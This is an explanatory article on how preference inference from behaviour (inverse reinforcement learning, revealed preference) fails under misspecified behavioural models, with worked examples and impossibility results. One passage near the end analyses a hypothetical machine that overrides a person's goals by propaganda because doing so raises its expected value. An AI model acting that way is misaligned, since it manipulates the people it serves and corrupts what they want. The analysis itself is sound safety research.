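# Misspecified Models of How Human Behaviour Reveals Preferences

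## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and what can be wrong in the inference

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. A streaming service tries to do this when it uses someone's viewing history to choose the next film, and economists have tried to do it for most of a century with records of what people buy. In artificial intelligence, the best-developed version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a numerical goal and searches for behaviour that scores well on it, whereas IRL starts with behaviour and looks for a goal that would explain it.

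AI safety researchers care about inferring preferences from behaviour because goals are hard to write down by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even getting a robot to put a peg in a hole from camera images takes a non-trivial goal function, and most real tasks are much harder to specify. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines learn human values by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead. Steinhardt and Evans find this approach promising but wrote an essay on its pitfalls, most of which arise because values can't be observed directly. A system observes actions, and to infer values from them it needs an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour, called a behavioural model. If that assumption is wrong, the system can become confident in preferences that nobody has.

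### From actions to rewards

A reward function R assigns a number to each outcome or step to represent what the person prefers. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. Q(s, a) connects the two. It is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount factor γ.

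In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in terms of probability. Their learner doesn't look for a single reward function. It starts with a prior, a spread of probability over all the reward functions it considers possible, and updates that spread by Bayes' rule as it watches:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(actions | R)

The posterior, on the left, is proportional to the prior times the probability that a person with reward function R would have acted as this person did. If the actions are independent given R, that probability is a product with one term for each observed action.

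That last factor is the behavioural model. A designer has to supply it because the learner can't get it from the data, which record situations and actions but not rewards. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assumed that the person is trying to maximise total reward, that the person's policy doesn't change over time, and that the chance of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value. They chose the exponential form because it fitted the other assumptions and was, in their words, "easy to reason with".

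### The standard behavioural models

The simplest assumption is that preference and choice are the same thing. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed roughly this in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to define preferences in terms of choice and drop mental states from the theory. Economists mostly declined to go that far, but they kept the practice of inferring preferences from purchases, known as revealed preference. Under Samuelson's definition, a person who smokes prefers smoking, so there is no behavioural model to get wrong. Anyone who thinks people sometimes act against what they want needs a rule that distinguishes what people want from what they do.

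Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave IRL its first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and they assumed **optimality**:

π(a | s) > 0 only if a maximises Q(s, a)

This is very strict, because a single mistake by the person permanently rules out every reward function under which it would have been a mistake.

The **Boltzmann model** is more forgiving, and it's the one Ramachandran and Amir used:

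π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum running over every available action b

The rationality parameter β sets how closely the person's choices track value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the model approaches optimality. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a more general rule, in which each option has a strength and people choose it with probability proportional to that strength, so the odds between two options don't depend on which others are available. If the strength is exp(βQ), Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model is still the default. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions that models of irrational people exist but adopts the Boltzmann model, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adopts it, calling it the "standard Boltzmann rationality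 model".

With only two items to choose from, the formula shrinks to the **Bradley-Terry model**:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

When a person chooses between two items, the probability of picking each one depends only on β and the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 1, the person picks the better item 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a reward model fitted to people's judgements, usually relies on this two-item version.

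The third standard model, **maximum causal entropy**, came out of work on taxi drivers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collected location traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, more than 100,000 miles of driving, and tried to recover what the drivers valued in a route. They applied the exponential rule to whole routes at once, so that two routes with equal reward are equally likely. That works when actions have certain outcomes. Where outcomes are partly a matter of luck, Gleave and Toyer explain, the same recipe introduces a bias towards uncertain and possibly risky actions, and Ziebart's later causal version fixes this. In that version the person's policy maximises

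E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the choice at each step is, and α is the weight on it. The person in this model gets a bonus for being unpredictable, which sounds odd as psychology. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a defence. Someone choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster journey with several changes may well take the direct train, because it leaves less room for error, and the entropy term captures some of that caution. For a one-off choice the model is identical to the Boltzmann model with β = 1/α. The two come apart over sequences of choices.

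A small example in the taxi paper shows how much the two rules can differ. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Under the whole-route rule, each route gets a third of the traffic. Under the Boltzmann rule, which Ziebart and colleagues apply at each junction with β = 1, the driver first faces an even choice between two roads, so the separate route gets half the traffic and the other two get a quarter each. If a learner sees traffic split evenly in thirds, it infers under the whole-route rule that drivers have no preference among the routes, but under the Boltzmann rule that they dislike the separate route by ln 2, or about 0.69 units of reward. The data are the same in both cases, so the inferred dislike comes entirely from the behavioural model.

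On the real taxi data, the route-based model's best prediction overlapped with 78.8% of the distance of trips held back for testing, compared with 77.3% for the junction-based model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. These scores measure how accurately each method predicted routes. The experiment could not test whether the inferred preferences were correct, because there was no independent record of what the drivers valued.

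### Scarce data, ambiguity and error

A learner can fail to find a person's reward function for three quite different reasons, and they call for different responses.

The inference may be wrong because it rests on too little data. If a customer chooses tea over coffee three times out of four, the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 gives a best estimate of 1.1 for the utility gap in tea's favour, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the customer might prefer coffee. After 400 visits at the same rate, the standard error falls to 0.12, leaving almost no doubt that the customer prefers tea.

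More visits won't help with unidentifiability, where two or more reward functions fit the data equally well however much data there is. Ng and Russell ran into this straight away, because a reward function that gives zero to everything makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir drew a four-state example in which three sensible reward functions account for the same policy, which was their reason for wanting a probability distribution over reward functions. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which policy is best. Gleave and Toyer note that other differences do change it, though perhaps only in situations where the learner never observed the person. Skalse and Abate prove that for all the standard models the ambiguity does no damage so long as the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned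 it, but there is no such guarantee in other environments. A Bayesian learner's posterior does at least represent the ambiguity, because it stays spread over all the candidates.

Misspecification is the case where the true process that produced the data lies outside the set of models the learner considers. The process here means the reward function together with the rule that turns it into behaviour. Skalse and Abate think some misspecification is more or less unavoidable outside narrow domains, since a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. An earlier paper of theirs, Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has a neat way of writing the problem down. Let g be the rule by which the person's true reward function produces behaviour, and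 let f be the rule the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function for which

f(learned reward) = g(true reward)

If f and g are the same rule, any remaining ambiguity is unidentifiability. If they differ, the equation can still hold, in which case the learner reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly but has the wrong reward function.

In one example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours has to conclude that they wanted something else, perhaps a walk. In another example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time, and a model that has the goal right but some details slightly wrong could easily score lower. Training a system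 to predict actions therefore does not particularly favour the second model.

The standard models allow for mistakes, but only random ones. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random errors. Human errors, however, often push choices in a consistent direction. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, list persistent false beliefs, poor planning and a pull towards immediate rewards as examples. If a bias keeps steering someone away from an option they prefer, a learner that models only random error will infer that they don't prefer it.

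### Bob, who would rather not smoke

Evans and colleagues consider someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wants to quit. In an invented version with numbers, Bob values a day without smoking at 1 more than a day with it, so the true gap, R(not smoking) − R(smoking), is +1. He is addicted and smokes on 80% of days. A learner observes him, using a Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1.

If the learner's model were true of Bob, he would abstain on 73% of days. He abstains on 20%. The learner has one number to adjust, the gap, and it has to find the value at which the formula gives 0.2:

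1 / (1 + exp(−gap)) = 0.2, so gap = ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39

The learner infers that Bob likes smoking, and by a wider margin than he in fact dislikes it.

The standard error of this estimate is 1/√(n × 0.2 × 0.8) after n days. After 100 days it is 0.25, which puts the 95% interval at about −1.88 to −0.90. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, it is 0.025 and the interval runs from −1.44 to −1.34. The interval is ten times narrower, but the estimate still has the wrong sign, so a system that used it to shop for Bob would buy him cigarettes.

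A better prior doesn't correct the error. Even if the learner starts with a normal prior centred on the true value of +1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, Bob's record moves the peak of its posterior below zero in about two weeks. The peak is about −0.95 after 100 days and −1.38 after 10,000. Allowing for uncertainty about β doesn't correct the error either. The data determine only the product of β and the gap, so at β = 3 the inferred gap is −0.46 instead of −1.39, and no positive β makes it positive.

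A behavioural model that allows for addiction would help. It could include a term c for the strength of the craving, so that Bob's chance of abstaining depends on the gap minus c. The learner would then consider the true combination, a gap of +1 with a craving of 2.39, which gives a 20% chance of abstaining. But a gap of −1.39 with no craving gives the same 20%, as does every combination in between. The model is no longer misspecified, but Bob's preference is now unidentifiable. This is still an improvement, because the learner has a wide posterior and might ask Bob, though his smoking record alone will never narrow it. The first learner was confident only because its designer had fixed c at zero, probably without realising that this was an assumption.

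The example stipulates that Bob does not prefer smoking, but his behaviour alone could not establish this. One could still object, with Samuelson, that he does prefer it and his regrets are just talk. Whether a wrong inference matters also depends on what the system is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish using IRL to imitate or predict behaviour, where it isn't fundamentally important whether the learned reward matches the person's real intentions, from using it to find out what someone wants. A shop can use the figure of −1.39 to decide how many packets to stock for Bob, but an assistant meant to act on his behalf can't use it as a measure of what he wants.

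### What more data does to a wrong model

The error in Bob's case is unusually hard to detect. In statistics, a model counts as misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) uses this definition. Bob's learner is not misspecified in this sense, because it correctly predicts that he smokes on 80% of days. Its error is in the link it assumes between behaviour and reward, so no comparison of its predictions with Bob's actual smoking would reveal it.

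More often, the predictions are wrong too. Suppose that Bob smokes on 80% of the days when there are cigarettes in the house and on 40% of the days when there aren't, that the two kinds of day are equally common, and that the learner's model allows for only one gap. The learner estimates that gap as ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.41, which corresponds to smoking on 60% of days and is wrong for both kinds. After 10,000 days, the standard error is about 0.02. In this case, at least, anyone who separates the days with cigarettes in the house from the days without will see that something is wrong.

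The compromise at −0.41 is an instance of a general result. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that when the true distribution lies outside the model, the posterior still concentrates on the member of the model closest to the truth. The closest member is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over data from the true process, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability. The learner therefore converges on the best-fitting wrong model. The theorem requires that the prior put enough probability near that closest member and that the model not be too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the assumption statisticians usually make about the prior isn't enough by itself.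 These conditions aren't a problem for a model as simple as a one-number model of Bob.

A bad prior and a bad behavioural model therefore have different effects as data accumulate. Jewson notes that the influence of the prior fades, while more data generally doesn't alleviate the effect of misspecification. Misspecification also makes the posterior's width unreliable, because it no longer matches how much the estimate would vary across fresh datasets. A partial remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. This makes the learner more cautious without changing the value its estimate approaches. If each of Bob's days counted for a tenth of a day, 10,000 of them would still leave the estimate at −1.39, with a standard error of 0.08.

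This matters for a popular idea in AI safety. A machine with a fixed objective is dangerous if the objective is wrong, so perhaps the designer should instead have it start out uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. (Assistance games, in which a machine serves a person's reward function without knowing what that function is, formalise this idea.) Bob's learner already worked this way, and its prior over his preferences could have been as wide as anyone liked. But the designer had also given it a value for β, a list of the options open to Bob, and a craving term set to zero, and the learner could not revise any of them. A designer who replaces a fixed objective with uncertainty over objectives still needs to ask what else is fixed by hand, and how much harm it can do if it's wrong.

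## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

One response is to have the system learn a person's biases and reward function together, with neither specified by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to do this. When Armstrong presented the result to other AI safety researchers in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, the editor who introduced the post wrote that a system could not learn both "without more assumptions."

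### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word planner for the rule that leads from preferences to behaviour. A planner p takes in a reward function R and puts out a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner covers everything about how a person pursues what they want, including skill, ignorance, impatience and addiction. "Always do the worst thing available" is also a planner. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a person's policy if p(R) is exactly that policy.

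The observer in this set-up knows the environment and the person's complete, deterministic policy, meaning exactly what they would do in every possible situation. It therefore can't learn anything more by watching the person, and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof, which the paper calls trivial, takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone places no restriction on what the person wants. In Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian terms, the learner needs the probability of the behaviour given R, and it can't calculate this without first assigning probabilities to planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no description of what is the case settles what ought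 to be.

Other kinds of ambiguity in IRL are milder. If a person acts optimally, an observer can clear up much of the ambiguity that matters by watching them in enough different environments. New environments don't help separate preferences from mistakes here, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

Suppose that a machine has to act on the person's behalf anyway. Its regret is the value it loses by following its own policy π instead of the best one for the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues on machines with corrupted reward signals:

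max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret possible for any policy and any R)

The largest possible regret, M, is the gap between the best and worst achievable values under some reward function R. If the machine's policy is worth V under R, it is worth −V under −R. Its regret is therefore (best − V) under R and (V − worst) under −R. These add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. Since behaviour can't rule out either R or −R, the machine risks a regret of at least M/2 whatever policy it follows. With a single drink to serve and rewards between −1 and 1, M is 2. A machine that always serves tea could have a regret of 2, but choosing the drink by coin toss reduces the worst-case regret to 1 on average.

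### Five explanations of a café customer

A customer orders tea on ordinary days but coffee whenever the café's chalkboard advertises it. Most people who knew her would say she prefers tea and is easily swayed by chalkboards. The table compares this explanation with four others and shows what a machine would order for her if it maximised the reward function in each row.

| Planner | Reward function | Machine's order, ordinary day | Machine's order, chalkboard day |
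|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: picks the better drink, but obeys the chalkboard | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Indifferent: puts out her actual orders whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Either | Either |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she orders, 0 for the other drink | Tea | Coffee |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she orders, 0 for the other drink | Coffee | Tea |
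| Negated sensible: picks the worse drink, but obeys the chalkboard | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Coffee | Coffee |

All five rows predict every order she will ever place, but their recommendations together cover every possible combination of drinks. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Under the greedy pair none of her orders is ever a mistake, while under the anti-greedy pair all of them are.

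The bottom row comes from a trick that works on any pair. Define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so that it treats every reward as a cost. If it then receives the negated reward function, the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A person who wants R and always acts to maximise it behaves the same way as a person who wants −R but always acts to minimise it. Any explanation of someone's behaviour therefore has an alternative that fits equally well, in which they want the opposite.

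### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

The main contribution of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) is to show that a prior favouring simple explanations doesn't get round Theorem 1. Such a prior is the natural response to the sillier of these explanations, and it usually gets round other No Free Lunch theorems, which show that learning is impossible without assumptions. A referee whose report appears on the paper's NeurIPS page thought that the No Free Lunch part added little to Everitt's theorem, and urged that the paper emphasise simplicity instead.

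Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Starting from the policy, a few lines of code are enough to build each degenerate pair. The indifferent planner is just the policy with an input that it ignores. The reward for "whatever she orders" is a check on whether an action matches the policy, and the greedy planner is a loop that looks for the biggest number. Putting these together gives

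K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where K is complexity and c covers the extra code. A programming language is "c-reasonable" if these constructions, and the negation trick, never add more than c to the length of a program. Proposition 7 states that in such a language all three degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest compatible pair. By Proposition 8, the negated twin of any pair is within c of the original.

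The strength of the "within c" result depends on the size of c. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit of program, so a pair that needed 20 more bits would start at odds of about a million to one against. The NeurIPS referee made a similar complaint about the draft, which gave no upper limit for a constant that could be large. The published argument doesn't calculate c for any actual language either. This hardly seems to matter for the negated twin. In the café example, the twin only requires swapping "better" for "worse" and adding a minus sign, and there's no reason to expect the version with the true preference to be shorter. The degenerate pairs need only a little more code. All the compatible pairs make the same predictions, so no observation can change the relative odds that the prior gives them.

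The choice of language also offers a way around the result. One could design a language in which the string "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and note that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Such a language could give the right answer, but its designer would have to work out that answer first.

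### What remains a conjecture

The propositions do not establish how complex the sensible pair is. If its complexity is also within c of the minimum, a simplicity prior gives no good reason to choose it over the degenerate pairs. If its complexity is far above the minimum, the prior favours the wrong answers. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is far above, but they state this as a conjecture (Conjecture 9) and argue for it only qualitatively. A formal proof would need a formal definition of a sensible explanation, and finding one would more or less solve the original problem.

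One reason they give for the conjecture is that human biases are intricate. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to reproduce these details. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the details of a person's anchoring are already in their policy, so every compatible pair must reproduce them.

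The conjecture requires the sensible pair to contain information that the policy doesn't, and the evidence for this is that people disagree about which behaviour is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky studied a famous puzzle about choosing between gambles, their subjects disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So picking one sensible account of a person requires specifying whose judgement it reflects, and perhaps at what time. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the extra information is large. Singling out one account from a thousand rivals takes about ten bits, and without a figure for c we can't tell whether that is a lot. The paper also notes, as an indication and not a proof, that people have been trying to find a simple theory of human rationality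 for several thousand years.

The NeurIPS referee called the draft's version of this assumption strong and unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation. Even if the conjecture is false, the propositions still imply that a simplicity prior cannot separate the sensible pair from the degenerate ones by more than c bits.

### Attempts to get round the result

Choosing between explanations that make identical predictions matters more when inferring preferences than it does in physics, so the argument need not count against scientists' routine use of simplicity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but an engineer could use either to build the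 same satellite. Two explanations of a person can also make identical predictions while assigning the person different reward functions, and a machine that maximises one may do something horrible by the standards of the other. A commenter on the post points out that people would act as if they wanted heroin if they tried it, so a machine could wrongly conclude that they do want it and that their present abstinence is a mistake.

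Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains even if one also counts a program's running time, at least when planners can take a reward function's code as input. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or the reward alone, doesn't help, since each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude those three pairs but admit hybrids, such as a customer who is greedy on ordinary days and indifferent on chalkboard days.

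A commenter on *Reward learning summary* suggested an "evolutionary prior" that favours planners in proportion to how well they would do on a randomly chosen reward function. This prior penalises the anti-greedy planner severely and the indifferent planner somewhat. But in a one-step choice like the café's, it gives the greedy planner the top score, so we would still infer that the customer sincerely wants coffee on chalkboard days. Armstrong has said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to include "humans are fully rational", and a prior that favours competence also favours that assumption.

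A more serious objection is that people infer preferences from behaviour every day. We agree that the café customer prefers tea without having seen her complete policy. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that No Free Lunch applies to humans as well, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. These **normative assumptions**, as the two call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and about what counts as approximately rational. This reply is in some tension with the case for Conjecture 9, which relies on how much people disagree, but they can both be true if people agree on the broad outline (she doesn't secretly hate tea) and differ over the details. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions would be enough, and that the rest could be learned from data.

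Asking the person might seem simpler. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), which concerns models built from a person's own records, includes a proof that the paper limits to passive archives.

Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same archive of a person's behaviour, but the person prefers action a₀ in one and a₁ in the other. A procedure that uses only the archive has the same probability of choosing a₀ in both worlds, and likewise for a₁. Since these two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the procedure is right no more than half the time in at least one of the worlds. A longer archive of the same kind doesn't change this, but reliable statements of preference could distinguish the two worlds.

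It is hard to establish that what people say about their preferences is reliable, because speech is behaviour too. The customer's statement "I prefer tea" is one more output of her policy, and the greedy pair explains it by giving her a reward for saying those words. A learner that takes her at her word assumes that she is sincere and knows her own mind. That's often a sensible assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change what people report about their values.

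In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid people to report which principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices broke those principles. Many wanted to follow the standard principles and revised their choices to fit. Concluding that the original choices were mistakes requires assuming that the revised ones have more authority. Most people would probably accept that assumption, but the choices themselves don't establish it.

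Looking inside a person's head might separate preferences from mistakes where behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big and have worked out from his confidence that she will probably lose. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a computer program, one could tell which she had by reading the code to see whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is above a half or below it.

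This tells us more than watching her play, because the two programs differ internally even when they behave the same way. But it works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. Steven Byrnes, commenting on one of Armstrong's posts, guessed that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without a function that maps brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases.

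A machine that can influence people has a further problem, because it will have caused some of the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a machine that can override a person's policy, by propaganda or something worse. Afterwards the person eagerly pursues a new goal, and one explanation that fits this behaviour is that they always wanted to pursue that goal in such circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person left alone achieves 10 units of what they really want, and that after the override they would achieve 9.5 units of that and 100 units of the new, much easier goal. If the machine gives this explanation a probability of only 1%, interfering has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is higher than the 10 from leaving the person alone.

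### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. His "easy goal inference problem" gives the learner unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He regards the problem as wide open, even for a human making simple decisions in a toy universe.

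Christiano says the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", because making a behavioural model more accurate, the normal way to improve one, doesn't remove the person's mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of a person yields a perfect imitation of them, mistakes included. (The greedy row of the table shows such an imitation, which orders coffee on chalkboard days.) To do better than the person, a machine has to discard some of their behaviour, and only the model of their errors specifies which parts.

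Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, he doesn't claim that the problem is impossible. He thinks it is already solved in narrow domains such as driving, where people are roughly rational and a crude model of their errors is good enough. He thinks the same approach probably won't work for designing a city. He also suspects that better cognitive science might show the question to be badly defined. Then there would be no correct split between preference and mistake for a machine to find, which would be more troubling than having too little evidence to find it.

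### How economists restrict the possible mistakes

Economists have a version of the impossibility result that holds even when people choose rationally. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, let a person's happiness with an option depend on what else was on the menu, and prove that any pattern of rational choices is consistent with any menu being the one that makes the person happiest. Adding a million units of happiness to every option on one menu doesn't change which option is best on that menu, so the person's choices stay the same.

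Kőszegi and Rabin's extreme example is a woman who always chooses cake over painful death but would be happiest if someone imposed painful death on her with no alternative. Letting her choose between menus wouldn't reveal this, because she prefers cake whenever both outcomes are within her reach. We can reject this example by common sense, but other cases are less obvious. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that these people might still be happier if someone else gave both parties $10, because they may dislike getting less than the stranger but dislike hurting the stranger even more.

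IRL has the same gap when the learner knows the planner exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that if people follow the entropy-based model, their behaviour determines the reward only up to a term of the form γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where s′ is the situation that follows s and Φ can be any bounded function of the situation. Choices show how the actions available in a situation compare, but not how good the situation itself is.

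So every theory of welfare assumes something that choices can't confirm. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) conclude that economists may as well choose assumptions that allow for mistakes. They propose that economists start with situations where it is obvious what people want, and use people's bets to infer their beliefs. If the beliefs don't match the true probabilities, the economists have found a mistake. They can then write a general theory of the mistake and use it to infer preferences where they are less obvious.

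Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, give an example with a fair coin. After three heads in a row, a woman chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The bet she chooses pays $2.50 less on average. When she has seen no previous flips, she chooses the better bet. If she values money equally whichever way the coin lands, she must think that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy.

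Now she bets on fruit, again after three heads. She prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Let q be her probability for tails, and let a and o be the positive values she puts on an apple and an orange. If the values simply add up, her choice means that

4a(1 − q) + 4oq > 5o(1 − q) + 5aq

At q = 0.5 no positive values satisfy this, so a learner that assumes she understands coins can't explain her choice. If she thinks tails is sufficiently likely (q above 5/9), o must be greater than a, so she prefers oranges. If she instead believed in streaks and put q below 4/9, the same choice would show that she prefers apples. Her money bets show which of these beliefs she holds, and therefore which fruit she prefers. As Kőszegi and Rabin put it, her behaviour reveals her preferences without implementing them.

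The method doesn't refute Theorem 1, because one can still insist that the woman is perfectly rational and enjoys betting on tails after heads. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that a rational model of this kind can always reproduce the behaviour, but they reject it because it is psychologically odd and useless in new settings. The assumption that people don't care which way a coin lands is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but so weak that hardly anybody would dispute it.

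Addiction is a harder case. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had just had a dose offered significantly less than those who were going without, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. This is good evidence that addicts misjudge their future cravings, and similar evidence could help with Bob, the reluctant smoker. But somebody still has to decide whether Bob's craving is a mistake or part of what he wants. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that in simple settings one can't distinguish a person who naively expects to resist temptation from a rational person who hates having to restrain herself.

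Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the search for hidden preferences altogether. They describe a choice by its options together with a frame, meaning a feature of the situation that affects the choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. The order of the options and the presence of an anchoring number are typical frames. They then define

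x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame

This relation has no cycles, so one can always use it to compare policies. It is also the most discriminating rule that never overrules a person's choices. However, it often leaves options unranked. The café customer sometimes orders coffee when tea is available and sometimes does the reverse, so P* ranks neither drink above the other.

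An analyst can get an answer by excluding the chalkboard days from the choices that count, which leaves tea as the preferred option. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions but don't claim that the choices justify them. If someone wants one thing the day before and another in the moment, some will argue that the cool-headed choice is the better guide, and others that people only appreciate a reward when it's in front of them. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy," they write. P* would be a cautious rule for a machine acting on someone's behalf, but the machine could never use it to identify a mistake among the choices that count.

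In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show that assumptions about how frames affect people can narrow down their preferences or, if strong enough, identify them exactly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences behind them. They think this approach assumes that there is a rational agent inside the person. If there isn't one, any neat reward function that a learner recovers is partly made up, and Christiano's worry about a badly defined question applies to the economists as well.

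### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work hasn't overturned the impossibility result, and much of it takes the result as a starting point. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates it and describes research that uses the economists' method of fitting a behavioural model on tasks where the reward is known. One group, for instance, estimated people's driving skill by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles.

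*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from professional tennis. Researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and placed some reasonable restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs. They could then identify how servers thought their choice of serve affected their chances of winning. Few people would question the assumed reward, but it's much harder to name the reward when someone is choosing a career or deciding whether to have another cigarette.

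What an observer can infer also depends on how much it assumes about the person's behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero over time, it can in general infer only their favourite action in each situation, not how they rank the others. If it assumes that they follow the Boltzmann model, it can bound the error in its estimate of the reward, with a bound that depends on how often the person visits each situation. This stronger assumption isn't very realistic, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every action.

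*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback can give language models useful policies, but that the reward it learns doesn't measure people's welfare unless one adds assumptions about how their judgements relate to their welfare.

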